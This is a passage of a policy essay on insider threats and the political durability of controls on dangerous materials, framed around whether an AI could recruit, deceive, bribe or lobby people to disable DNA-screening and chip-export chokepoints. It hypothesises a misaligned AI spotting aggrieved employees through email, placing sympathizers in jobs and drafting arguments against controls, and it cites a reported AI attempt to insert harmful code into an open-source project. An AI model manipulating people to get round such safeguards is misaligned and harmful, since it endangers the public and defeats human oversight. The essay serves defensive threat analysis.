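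### Deception

Deception is the easiest of these to measure, because testers can count the failures as well as the successes. In GAO's test of the controls on radioactive material, one of three fictitious companies got a license. With only three attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. A few hundred attempts would give a useful figure and harm nobody.

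The people who fail such tests are usually behaving normally. Bunn and Sagan quote a security researcher who thinks careless or complacent staff are a greater danger than malicious ones, partly because they often help outsiders without meaning to. In the mid-2000s Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute that had two radiation detectors in the hallway outside a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays, work in the next building set off the more sensitive detector, so the staff turned it off, and everyone who worked there knew this. An AI could have learned it by chatting with one of them about their week, without asking anyone to betray anything.

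In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried and failed to get harmful code into an open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) credits the failure largely to human vigilance. A student who had raised the alarm told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him second-guess himself, but that he held firm after asking a Claude chatbot for a second opinion. An AI therefore helped the defense as well as the attack, even though the same company made both AIs. One failed attempt is not enough to usefully estimate how often such attempts would work.

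### Conversion

Some of the clearest cases of conversion involve bodyguards. In June 1984 the Indian government attacked Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Officials then suggested posting Sikh bodyguards only on the outer edge of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's compound. She refused because she thought she could not claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. In October two of her Sikh guards killed her. One was her personal favorite, who had guarded her for years. Bunn and Sagan, who describe this case, also report that serving members of Pakistan's military, working with al-Qaeda, twice came close to killing President Pervez Musharraf.

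Conversion has also happened at nuclear sites. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, a fencing champion working with the African National Congress, set off explosives at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant. The plant had not yet begun operating, and he apparently did not intend to spread radioactivity.

In all these cases a political movement or a public event did much of the persuading. Gandhi's guards did not need anyone to explain why the attack on the temple mattered. An AI trying to turn a DNA reviewer against her employer would have no such event to use, though she might already have a grievance, as many employees do. A 2008 study of IT sabotage by Moore, Capelli and Trzeciak, which Bunn and Sagan cite, found that 92% of cases followed a setback at work, such as a demotion or a dispute with the employer. An AI assistant that reads a company's email could identify employees who had just had one.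 Bunn and Sagan say that employers can reduce resentment cheaply by acting on complaints and dealing with bullying bosses. That would leave an AI with fewer people to persuade, though few would call it a persuasion defense.

Converts don't always use their access. Ilyass Boughalab had clearance for the vital areas of a Belgian nuclear plant when he left to fight for Islamic State, as Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* recounts. He had nothing to do with the sabotage of the plant almost two years later. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, with unescorted access to everything except the vital areas. Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Neither man is known to have used his job to help his cause. That is mildly reassuring, though an AI might advise a convert to stay in his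 job.

The Church of Scientology worked in the opposite order, starting with believers and then finding them jobs. In the 1970s its intelligence arm, the Guardian's Office, placed members in US agencies that held files on the church, including the Internal Revenue Service and the Justice Department. These members, some of them clerks and secretaries, copied thousands of pages of documents, and the church didn't have to recruit any existing civil servants. The operation began to fail in 1976, when a librarian at a Washington courthouse grew suspicious of two men using false government identification, and FBI agents questioned them. One of the two later surrendered and cooperated, and the FBI raided church offices in 1977. Courts convicted eleven members, including the founder's wife, Mary Sue Hubbard.

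An AI could copy this approach by encouraging a sympathizer to apply for a job at a DNA company. It would not have to persuade a current employee to betray colleagues she knows and a job she may like, which is the hardest part of conversion. The company's vetting would have to catch an applicant who might have a clean record and no obvious link to anyone dangerous. But the church had thousands of devoted members to choose from and a full-time staff to direct them, and its operation still left witnesses who could testify against it.

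### The anthrax letters

Some insiders act without being recruited. In the fall of 2001 someone mailed at least five letters containing anthrax spores to reporters and politicians. At least 22 people developed anthrax, and five of them died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at a US Army laboratory that studied the disease, had sent the letters and acted alone. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies committee reviewed only the scientific part of the FBI's case and found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

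If the FBI was right, nobody deceived, converted, bribed or threatened Ivins. He already had lawful access to the bacterium, so there was no purchase to screen. Bunn and Sagan think he mainly wanted to renew national interest in the threat of anthrax, which would also have made his vaccine work more relevant. They think he probably didn't intend to kill. They also describe a milder case at the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania, where a worker, Oleg Savchuk, allegedly put a virus into the control system to show that security needed improving.

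These cases suggest a kind of persuasion between deception and conversion. Even if an AI could never get a biologist to support mass murder, it might encourage one who already believes the public needs a warning, and mislead him about how much harm the warning would do. Loyalty checks would probably miss him because he would consider himself loyal.

### The Rajneeshees

The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, created their own government and laboratory, so they didn't have to infiltrate existing ones. In 1981 they bought a ranch in Wasco County, Oregon, and began to build a city on it called Rajneeshpuram. They also moved into the nearby town of Antelope, which had only a few dozen residents. In 1982 they outvoted those residents and won control of the town council, so they held office themselves and didn't need to corrupt the officials. They later renamed the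 town Rajneesh.

The county was harder to win. Its commission had a say over building at the commune, and many residents distrusted the newcomers. Two of the three commission seats were up for election in November 1984. According to History News Network's *Has Any American City Ever Faced Biological Warfare?*, about 4,000 new residents were living at the commune, and the plotters thought their votes could swing the election if enough people in The Dalles, the county's main town, were too sick to vote. The group also brought in homeless people from other cities and tried to register them to vote.

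The commune had a licensed medical laboratory, which gave it lawful access to salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. In September and October 1984, followers contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in The Dalles. They made 751 people ill and put 45 in the hospital, but nobody died. This seems to have been a rehearsal for a larger attack on election day, which the group never carried out. Its plan to win the county collapsed after election officials required new voters to show their eligibility at hearings.

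Health authorities blamed restaurant workers for the outbreak. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997), the epidemiologists' account, stresses how hard it is to investigate deliberate contamination. A few local people suspected the commune, but inquiries gradually stopped for lack of evidence, according to a history of the case published by Oxford University Press (2009). The truth came out about a year later because the commune's leaders quarreled, and Rajneesh accused some of his lieutenants and called for an investigation. The University of Oregon's *Apocalypse Here* notes that the former mayor of Rajneeshpuram and a laboratory assistant were among those who then talked to the authorities.

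The Rajneeshees show that converts to a cause can have legitimate access to a pathogen. A seller who checked the buyer's license would have found a real laboratory with a real license. The seller also could not have relied on an honest employee at the laboratory to object, because the nurse who oversaw it was one of the main plotters. But the case is weak evidence about the most dangerous pathogens, because Salmonella is not on the US list of the most tightly regulated agents, and a commune's medical laboratory could not have obtained smallpox in the same way.

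The leaders' hold over their followers also had limits, or at least the leaders acted as if it did, since they chose people they trusted and kept the plan from the rest. Bionity, an online encyclopedia, puts the number of followers involved at about twelve, or 0.3% of the 4,000 residents. The share who would have agreed could have been higher, because most residents didn't know about the plan. The figure also doesn't apply to a stranger at a DNA company, since these twelve had already rearranged their lives around the group. The Rajneeshees were poor at persuading people outside the commune. Like Aum Shinrikyo, they could find members willing to attack the public but could not win its votes.

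### Bribery and coercion

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer support agents. Weiss and Roberts (2025) report in Fortune that the criminals obtained the personal data of tens of thousands of customers. The agents had copied names, addresses, account details and images of identity documents, according to Claims Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025). The criminals planned to use this information to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. They also demanded $20 million from the company, which refused and offered the same sum for information about the criminals.

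The criminals paid Coinbase support agents and lied to customers. Fewer than 1% of Coinbase's monthly users were affected, but the company expected to spend between $180 million and $400 million putting things right, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025). Months before the ransom demand, Coinbase had detected through its own monitoring that staff were looking at records without a business reason, according to BeyondMachines' *Coinbase reports data breach caused by support agents*. Indian police arrested a former support agent in December.

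Coinbase attributed the theft to "a small group of insiders", according to *'Expect Imposters' Coinbase Tells Customers Whose Information Was Exposed in Data Breach* (Crouse, 2025). It is hard to estimate how often such recruitment succeeds without knowing how many agents the criminals approached. Copying customer records is also a much smaller betrayal than releasing a pathogen, and an agent could tell himself that nobody would die.

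Coercion can work on people who would refuse any bribe. The two bank officials in Northern Ireland gave in because robbers were holding their families. Bunn and Sagan cite an older RAND study by Reinstedt and Westbury, which looked at major crimes and concluded that such tactics often succeed. The robbers first came to the officials' homes dressed as policemen, so they too used deception to prepare for coercion.

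These cases support stronger chokepoints more than they support persuasion defenses. A course on manipulation would not have helped the bank officials, and the Coinbase agents knew they were taking bribes. A support system that showed each agent only the records needed for the current call would have limited what the agents could sell. The equivalent for a DNA company is a rule in its ordering system that reviewers can't override, even if they are bribed or threatened.

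### What the statistics count

Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, according to Bunn and Sagan. They think insiders were probably responsible for the other thefts too, because the thieves took the material without anyone noticing. One insider was Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee who in 1992 stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the Russian plant where he had worked for many years. He seems to have acted on his own initiative, hoping to sell it.

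This statistic gives the share of thefts that involve insiders, but recruitment is a question about the share of insiders who steal. Suppose 100,000 people work with such material for 20 years, and 20 of them steal some and no outsiders do. Insiders would have committed 100% of the thefts, but the chance that a given worker steals in a given year would be 1 in 100,000. The 100% figure mainly reflects how hard it is for outsiders to get in, which counts in favor of the physical controls.

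Bunn (2018) told a training course that there have been more real insider incidents than people often recognize. CRDF Global's *The Enduring Need to Protect Nuclear Material from Insider Threats* says there are only a few known examples of insiders trying to steal nuclear material or attack their workplace. Both could be right if people expect almost none. Bunn and Sagan call serious insider problems relatively rare.

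Other figures have the same limitation. In a RAND database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, which Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts. That share would be worrying if guards made up 10% of the staff, but if they made up 60%, it would mean they stole less per person than other staff. About 10% of the crimes in the database involved several insiders working together, yet nobody in a survey of nuclear security experts rated a conspiracy of insiders as a highly credible threat. The experts may have underestimated the risk, but the 10% can't simply be used as the degree of dependence between two DNA reviewers, because conspirators choose each other, while a company can choose the second reviewer at random.

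### Refusals, reports and vetting

The record of recruitment attempts leaves out nearly everyone who said no. An employee who ignores a strange message rarely ends up in a case study, and her employer may never hear about it. This makes recruitment look easier than it is. The record also leaves out insiders who were recruited but never caught. Refusals are probably far more common than hidden betrayals, but nobody has counted either.

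Persuasion experiments mostly involve small requests, such as changing one's mind about a policy or giving to charity. A reviewer who knowingly sends a pathogen to a terrorist would risk prison and help kill people. She would have time to think, and perhaps a colleague to talk to. An AI could begin by asking for harmless favors, as recruiters of spies often do, but the last step would still be large. So an AI that is good at changing opinions could still be bad at recruiting someone to help with an attack. This objection is much weaker for deception, because a deceived reviewer thinks she is approving an ordinary order.

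Vetting is similarly hard to judge because nobody can count the crimes it may have prevented by turning away applicants who would have caused harm or discouraging them from applying. Bunn and Sagan say that background checks are often not very effective. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests, and many thieves at non-nuclear sites gave no sign of being untrustworthy until long after their employers had hired them. But these examples include only people whom vetting let through.

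Colleagues often notice that something is wrong. In the study of IT sabotage, 97% of the insiders had already worried a supervisor or coworker, but their organizations had ignored the signs. Mobley called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and warned members of his union to look out if a holy war came, but apparently none of them reported it, although the rules required them to.

The US Army also failed to act on warning signs about Major Nidal Hasan, a psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He had defended suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors for years, and an FBI-led task force had obtained his emails to a suspected terrorist abroad. Removing him would have required a long, cumbersome process, and officers at his previous post knew he would soon be transferred. His performance reviews were all positive. Bunn and Sagan say these cases are extreme, but they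 also cite research suggesting that staff systematically underreport warning signs.

Reporting matters so much because one report can end a whole campaign, as in the earlier example of an AI that tries 100 laboratories one at a time. More generally, if each approach succeeds with probability s, each refusal ends the campaign with probability e, and the AI has plenty of people to try, the chance that it ever recruits one is

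s / [s + (1 − s)e].

With invented values, this gives:

| Chance that one approach succeeds (s) | 10% of refusals end the campaign | 1% do | 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

Making reviewers ten times harder to recruit helps about as much as making them ten times more likely to report an approach, at least when recruitment and reporting are both unlikely. Increasing reporting is probably easier. A company could give its staff one number to call, thank people who report something harmless, and send fake approaches to see how many staff call. These measures would work best against bribery, because an offer of money is hard to mistake for anything else. An AI that is trying to convert someone may seem like a pleasant online friend for months before it asks for anything. A reviewer who is being deceived can report it only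 if she sees through the story.

### Whether the record supports a rate

People in trusted posts have been recruited before, but the record doesn't support any particular rate. Even if 5,000 reviewers and officials worked for ten years without a single betrayal, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance of betrayal is below about 6 in 100,000 per person. Across 5,000 people, that still allows a 26% chance of at least one betrayal each year. None of those people would have faced a highly persuasive AI during those ten years, either.

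We can't tell from past insider cases whether an AI's chance of disabling a chokepoint through its operators is closer to 0.1% or 5%, but the cases do give some reason to expect success rates to differ by method. Deception and bribery have worked on ordinary employees within days or months, whereas most known converts had a movement behind them or a strong grievance. If an AI recruits operators at all, it will probably deceive many more of them than it converts.

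## How earlier controls on dangerous goods lost or kept political support

Authorizers leave a better record than recruited insiders, who hide what they have done. A legislature repeals a law or lets it lapse in public, and someone usually writes down who wanted the change and why.

### Why these controls are fragile

Suppose a control costs 20 firms $5 million a year each and reduces the expected damage from terrorism by $300 million a year, three times its total cost. If the control ended, each firm would save $5 million a year, while each of 250 million adults would lose $1.20. The firms can afford to hire lobbyists to oppose the control, but hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending it for $1.20.

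The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group lobbies successfully, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing. In a large group, one person's effort makes no noticeable difference, so self-interested members leave the work to others. In a small group, a single member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign. Having only a few suppliers makes a chokepoint easy to check, but it also makes the suppliers easy to organize as a lobby.

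In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. By this reasoning, a large company might defend an expensive control because smaller rivals can't afford to comply with it.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik compares what happened after the US passed reforms that served the general public at the expense of organized groups. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks, but Congress later added new ones. Airline deregulation lasted, partly because Congress abolished the agency that had protected established airlines and because companies then invested on the assumption that the new rules would stay. Patashnik concludes that a reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the old alliances and gives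 new groups a reason to defend it.

Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, that people believe government programs last forever because they notice only the ones that survive. He cited research by three political scientists, who found that a program has a 4% to 5% chance of being changed or ended in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 34% to 40% of programs are changed or ended within the decade.

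Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) argue in *After Enactment* that a Congress is most likely to cut or kill programs when its party makeup differs greatly from that of the Congress that created them. Their data cover 2,059 domestic programs enacted between 1971 and 2003. If the party that enacted a program loses 10% of its seats, the chance that Congress kills the program doubles, according to Good Authority's *The policy consequences of the 2010 election*. An ordinary bad election can therefore raise the risk by as much as AI persuasion hypothetically does in the earlier 20-year example.

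These figures are only a rough guide to controls on dangerous goods. They cover all kinds of domestic programs, and a program that Congress restructures may work better afterward. They also leave out cases where a control remains law but officials stop enforcing it.

### The chemical program that lapsed

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program (CFATS) in 2007 to cover sites with chemicals that a terrorist could release, steal or turn into a weapon. By 2023 the program had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026). Each of these had to meet 18 security standards, and inspectors were to visit every two years. The government also continuously checked about 500,000 people with access to sensitive areas against its terrorist watchlist, which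 cost about $500,000 a year, or a dollar per person.

Congress had given the program an end date and extended it four times. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports that the House voted 409–1 in July 2023 to extend it again. Senator Gary Peters then asked the Senate to pass the extension by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it, and the program expired that week.

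Olson's theory doesn't explain this well, because the companies that paid for the program wanted to keep it. In the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), Peters listed Dow, BASF, the US Chamber of Commerce and the main chemical and fertilizer associations as supporters of a five-year extension. Paul offered Stigler's explanation, that big businesses often like regulations because they become a barrier to new competitors. He also complained that his committee had held no hearings on whether the program worked, and argued that companies would protect their plants anyway because they had investments to protect and insurers to satisfy.

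Paul was right to ask for evidence that the program worked. His argument about incentives is weaker. An owner has good reason to prevent a fire at his own plant, but he would bear little of the harm if someone stole a drum of chemicals and used it in another city. A company also cannot check its staff against the terrorist watchlist without the government's help.

A dispute over a separate bill decided the vote. Paul offered to let the chemical security program continue if the Senate also passed his bill to identify duplicate government programs. Peters refused because other committees had concerns about that bill. Blocking the program did not require persuading a majority that chemical security was unnecessary.

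The program is still gone more than three years after Axios described companies as "temporarily" without federal help. Industry groups and law enforcement agencies support reviving it, and members of both parties have expressed interest, according to 3E, a chemical compliance company. Meanwhile, the government has been losing staff and data that would help run it. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) noted that the president's 2026 budget cited the program's end in proposing to cut $40 million and 178 positions. GAO found that active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year, and that the agency no longer keeps the old inspection data readily accessible. GAO recommended offering companies voluntary vetting, but DHS didn't agree. Officials had pointed to privacy problems and uncertainty about how many facilities would take part.

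The agency hasn't assessed how the lapse affected security, and a few years without an attack would be very weak evidence of its effect. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack was 1% with the program and is 2% without it. The chance of three years without an attack would be 97% with the program and 94% without it. So even if supporters are right that ending the program doubled the risk, they would probably have no attack to cite as evidence after three years.

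### The ammonium nitrate rules that never took effect

Ammonium nitrate is a fertilizer that can also be used as an explosive. Timothy McVeigh used it in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. In 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to register buyers and sellers and check them against the terrorist watchlist. DHS published a proposed rule in 2011 but never completed it. Chemical Facility Security News reported that the 2026 budget proposal still referred to a "delay in implementing" the rules.

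Here a visible disaster and an act of Congress were not enough to put the rules into effect. DHS had to decide which mixtures to cover and how a farm store would verify its customers, and no one had to publicly defend terrorists' access to explosives in order to delay those decisions. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from industry pressure and how much from the difficulty of the task. Either way, someone who wanted to stop the rules would have found it easier to encourage more study than to campaign for repeal.

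### The opioid law

Congress weakened a control on prescription opioids during the opioid crisis. Opioid distributors must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and report suspicious orders. Three companies handle 85% of US drug distribution, so distribution is close to a chokepoint. The DEA's strongest tool was the immediate suspension order, which could immediately stop a distributor, pharmacy or doctor that posed an "imminent danger" to the public from supplying controlled drugs.

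The U.S. Congress first defined that phrase in the *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016*, as "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious injury or drug abuse. The act also let companies submit a plan to correct their mistakes if they faced the slower process of losing their registration.

Drug distributors had sought the change for years, and the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Commerce called its passage an achievement for their association. In an investigation of the campaign, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How the drug industry derailed the DEA's war on painkillers* (2017), The Washington Post and 60 Minutes found that industry political committees gave at least $1.5 million to the 23 lawmakers who sponsored versions of the bill. A Justice Department official said in an internal email that the bill's author was Linden Barber,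 a former DEA lawyer who had gone on to represent drug companies.

The campaign's public argument was about patients. Barber (2015) told a House subcommittee that the bill would protect people with cancer, injuries and other legitimate needs, and would also protect the DEA's authority. Distributors also complained that the old law was vague and that the DEA communicated badly. Some patients shared these concerns. HNF's *Chronic pain advocacy* describes how more than 30 patient groups and professional societies later opposed repealing the law.

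People disagree about how much harm the law did. The DEA's chief administrative law judge wrote that it made suspending a company's operations for violating federal law "all but logically impossible." But the DEA had already sharply reduced its use of immediate suspension orders before the law passed. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) counts 59 orders in fiscal year 2011, 5 in 2015, 10 in 2016 and 6 in 2017. It concluded that there was too little data to judge the law's effect.

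Part of the earlier drop came from the end of a large operation against Florida clinics. The inspector general also heard that a federal judge had criticized the DEA's evidence, and found that investigators and agency lawyers worked badly together. The Philadelphia Inquirer article adds that industry lawyers, including Barber, argued that the undefined standard would not hold up in court. This worried some of the DEA's lawyers, and investigators said the legal office began to demand much stronger evidence. The argument had some merit, since appeals court judges had raised similar concerns. The episode shows how a plausible legal argument can weaken a control without anyone bribing its operators or changing the law.

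Both houses passed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act by unanimous consent. The White House drug policy office said it had deferred to the DEA, and a former budget official said neither the DEA nor the Justice Department had told the budget office about the change. Grassley (2017), in *Oversight of the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act*, said he would not have taken up the bill in the Senate committee he chaired if either agency had objected. But a senior DEA official told the Washington Post that the agency had fought the bill for years and accepted a deal because Congress would have passed it anyway. Under either account, several approvals that looked separate depended heavily on the DEA's position. An AI trying to weaken a control in this way might have needed to influence only that agency.

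Ashley (2017), in *Oversight of the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act*, testified for the DEA that the law had not eliminated the agency's authority, and that the agency had issued nine immediate suspension orders since the law passed. But she said the DEA supported changing the law to help it stop bad actors more effectively. Congress had not amended the law by September 2019, according to the official compilation, U.S. Congress' *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act* (2019).

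### Encryption, where loosening was right

For much of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon. A company could sell it freely to Americans but needed a license to export it, and the government readily approved only versions with short keys, which were easier to break. The FBI and the intelligence agencies argued that without these controls, criminals, terrorists and hostile governments could hide their messages.

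Software companies complained that US export controls on encryption were losing them sales to foreign competitors. Civil liberties groups argued that the controls restricted speech, and cryptographers warned that they made everyone less secure. In 1996 a National Research Council committee recommended relaxing them. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a message encrypted with a 56-bit key in under three days. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the controls violated the free speech rights of a mathematician who wanted to publish his code. By then more than half the House had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls, and in January 2000 the Clinton administration lifted most restrictions on commercial encryption.

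In Olson's terms, a small group of firms with a lot of money at stake defeated a control meant to protect everyone. Yet the firms were largely right. Encryption was a poor chokepoint because anyone could copy software across a border, and programmers in other countries could write their own. The controls also seriously weakened security for banks, hospitals and ordinary internet users, who needed strong encryption to keep out thieves. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the old weakened "export" encryption, and that attackers could exploit it to read supposedly secure traffic.

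The change did have a drawback, since police sometimes can't read messages that would help them solve a crime. But officials who dismissed the campaign as manipulation would have kept a bad rule, even though the campaign's evidence was public and others could test it.

### Controls that lasted

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material and check their accounts of it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program while the IAEA was inspecting its declared material. In response, the IAEA drew up an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. Most countries have since adopted it.

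Nuclear safeguards have an advantage that chemical security lacked, because the governments that benefit are few, powerful and strongly interested in whether a neighbor is building a bomb. Olson's collective action problem therefore affects them less. Suppliers of reactors and fuel also generally require safeguards as a condition of sale, which gives buyers a reason to accept them. The system still has serious gaps. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in 2025 after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites.

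US rules on dangerous pathogens grew stronger after each scare. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker with ties to white supremacists, obtained plague bacteria by mail from a large collection of microbes. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for lying on the order. The following year, Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it required laboratories to register the most dangerous pathogens they held and required people with access to them to pass a government background check.

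Scientists complained that the rules on dangerous pathogens slowed research, and some laboratories gave up their samples rather than comply. The government responded by adjusting the rules instead of repealing them. The law requires it to review its list of pathogens at least every two years, and officials have removed some organisms and added stricter rules for the most dangerous ones. Many of the laboratories also depend on government grants, so they are less free to fight the rules than a chip maker or a drug distributor.

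Pseudoephedrine is a cold medicine that people can turn into methamphetamine. A federal law passed in 2006 moved the medicine behind the pharmacy counter, limited how much each customer could buy and required stores to check identification and record sales. The number of home laboratories and dump sites that police found fell from about 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007. It then rose as methamphetamine makers sent groups to buy the legal limit at one store after another.

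The drug industry accepted these limits but opposed stricter ones. Manufacturers paid for an electronic system that blocks purchases over the limit, and lobbied against prescription requirements. Oregon and Mississippi required prescriptions anyway, but both had dropped the requirement by 2022. The weaker federal rule survives, perhaps because it inconveniences customers only slightly and leaves manufacturers with most of their sales. Its survival doesn't prove that it still does much good, since most methamphetamine in the United States now comes from Mexico, where producers largely use other chemicals.

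### What the survivors share

A dramatic event is not enough to keep a control alive. The ammonium nitrate rules followed one of the deadliest bombings in American history, and CFATS followed the September 11 attacks. Having a statute isn't enough either, because Congress passed laws for both. A more useful comparison is what happens to each control if legislators and officials do nothing:

| Control | If nobody acts | Industry's position | Result |
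|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-facility security | It expires | Wanted renewal | Lapsed in 2023 |
| Ammonium nitrate rules | They never begin | Unclear | Not completed |
| Opioid suspension orders | They remain available | Wanted limits | Narrowed in 2016 |
| Encryption export controls | They continue | Wanted them relaxed | Mostly lifted by 2000 |
| Nuclear safeguards | They continue | Mostly accepts them | In force, with gaps |
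| Pathogen rules | They continue | Accepts them, with complaints | In force |
| Pseudoephedrine limits | They continue | Accepts them, but opposed stricter ones | In force |

All three controls that lasted continue by default, and the organizations they regulate tolerate them. CFATS had its industry's support but needed Congress to keep renewing it. The opioid and encryption controls continued by default, but determined industries opposed them. This suggests that a control needs both advantages to last, though seven well-known cases can't establish a rule. Other explanations also fit, such as people fearing nuclear weapons and plague more than fertilizer.

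The pattern also supports Patashnik's view that a policy lasts when it changes who has a stake in it. Nuclear suppliers built safeguards into their contracts, and pharmacies built sales limits into their checkout systems. The same comparison for DNA screening and chip controls would ask whether each rule has an end date and whether suppliers would gain or lose without it.

### What these cases can't show about AI

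Only people were trying to weaken these controls, so the cases can't show how much AI would change the risk of losing one.

AI could supply the organization and expertise that the weaker side usually lacks. A misaligned AI could draft legal arguments, find sympathetic experts and write to every member of a committee, so a control might face an organized opponent even if no company wanted it gone. But AI could also help a control's scattered supporters overcome Olson's problem. Parents who had lost children to opioids could have used it to read the 2016 bill and explain what the new definition would do, when few lawmakers understood it.

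AI persuasion can also do less additional damage where a control is already very weak. Paul blocked CFATS for his own reasons, so a defense that made every senator immune to AI manipulation would not have saved the program, but removing its end date probably would have.

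## The politics of DNA screening and chip export controls since 2025

The controls that lasted continued by default, and the organizations they regulated could tolerate them. American DNA screening has its industry's support, but it depends on an executive policy that won't take full effect until October 2027. Chip export controls have a firmer legal basis but a much stronger opponent in Nvidia, which dominates the AI chip market.

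### How the United States replaced its DNA rule

For most of its history, DNA screening in the United States was voluntary. Mehta and Hopkins recount that a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without properly vetting the buyer, and that the industry responded by writing its own screening protocols. The government offered only guidance until April 2024, when the Biden administration published a framework that required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders.

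In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the Biden order on which the framework rested, but he didn't oppose screening. On 5 May 2025 he signed his own order, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. It called for stronger enforcement and some consideration of buyers without federal funding. The deadline passed in early August 2025, and the White House issued the new policy 15 months later, on 5 November 2026.

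Nobody seems to have campaigned for that delay. Some members of both parties wanted stricter screening, as did the largest suppliers. Still, for a year and a half the old framework was of doubtful standing and there was no new one. The ammonium nitrate rules had stalled in a similar way, although the government did eventually finish the new screening framework.

The new policy is stricter than the old framework. Suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to NTI. NIST will test suppliers and their screening software by simulating attacks, whereas the government used to rely largely on companies' own assurances. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. That gives universities a strong reason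 to monitor what their laboratories buy, but it could also give them a reason to lobby for milder penalties.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of these machines. Under the new policy, a machine must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorized it, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This partly answers the objection that chokepoints can't restrain people who already hold what an AI needs. A laboratory that owns a synthesizer would still need permission for each job, but not to use a virus it already has in storage.

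### Who the DNA policy leaves out

The new policy binds only recipients of federal life-science funding. The four people in the opening example, whom an AI persuaded to order a virus's DNA, presumably had no such funding. If so, the policy wouldn't require anyone to screen their order. Officials are supposed to carry out the policy in a way that encourages screening of every order, but NTI points out that the policy contains no means of achieving this.

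A DNA supplier with both publicly funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone. A supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening, and an AI looking for a lax supplier would try those companies first.

The policy is also legally weak because a later administration can revise it without Congress, and its own text calls for a review at least every four years. NIST will do its part only if it has the money, which matters most before October 2027 because suppliers can't use a verified screener until NIST has verified one. If all goes to plan, the policy will have been in full force for about 15 months when the next president takes office in January 2029.

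### Who supports DNA screening

Mehta and Hopkins say it is relatively rare for an industry to support requirements on itself. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, endorsed bills that would have followed the 2024 framework, and NTI says the major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole American market.

Nearly all the firms that sell DNA screening as a service are American, and Mehta and Hopkins suggest helping them with tax incentives and export credit. They compare this to drug testing, where strict federal standards created early demand for testing and gave American companies a lead abroad. If the support worked, screening would gain defenders whose income depended on it, which is roughly what Patashnik found in reforms that lasted.

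Such support carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends a rule to its own advantage. Mehta and Hopkins's worry about small suppliers is an example. A captured rule might survive for decades while doing more to keep out small competitors than to stop dangerous orders. Mehta and Hopkins propose publishing clear NIST standards and building a competitive market in screening services, so that a small supplier can hire a screener instead of building its own system. They also warn that a mandate could become a paperwork exercise without good ways of measuring whether screening works. Test orders would help, since a company can't pass them by filing the right forms.

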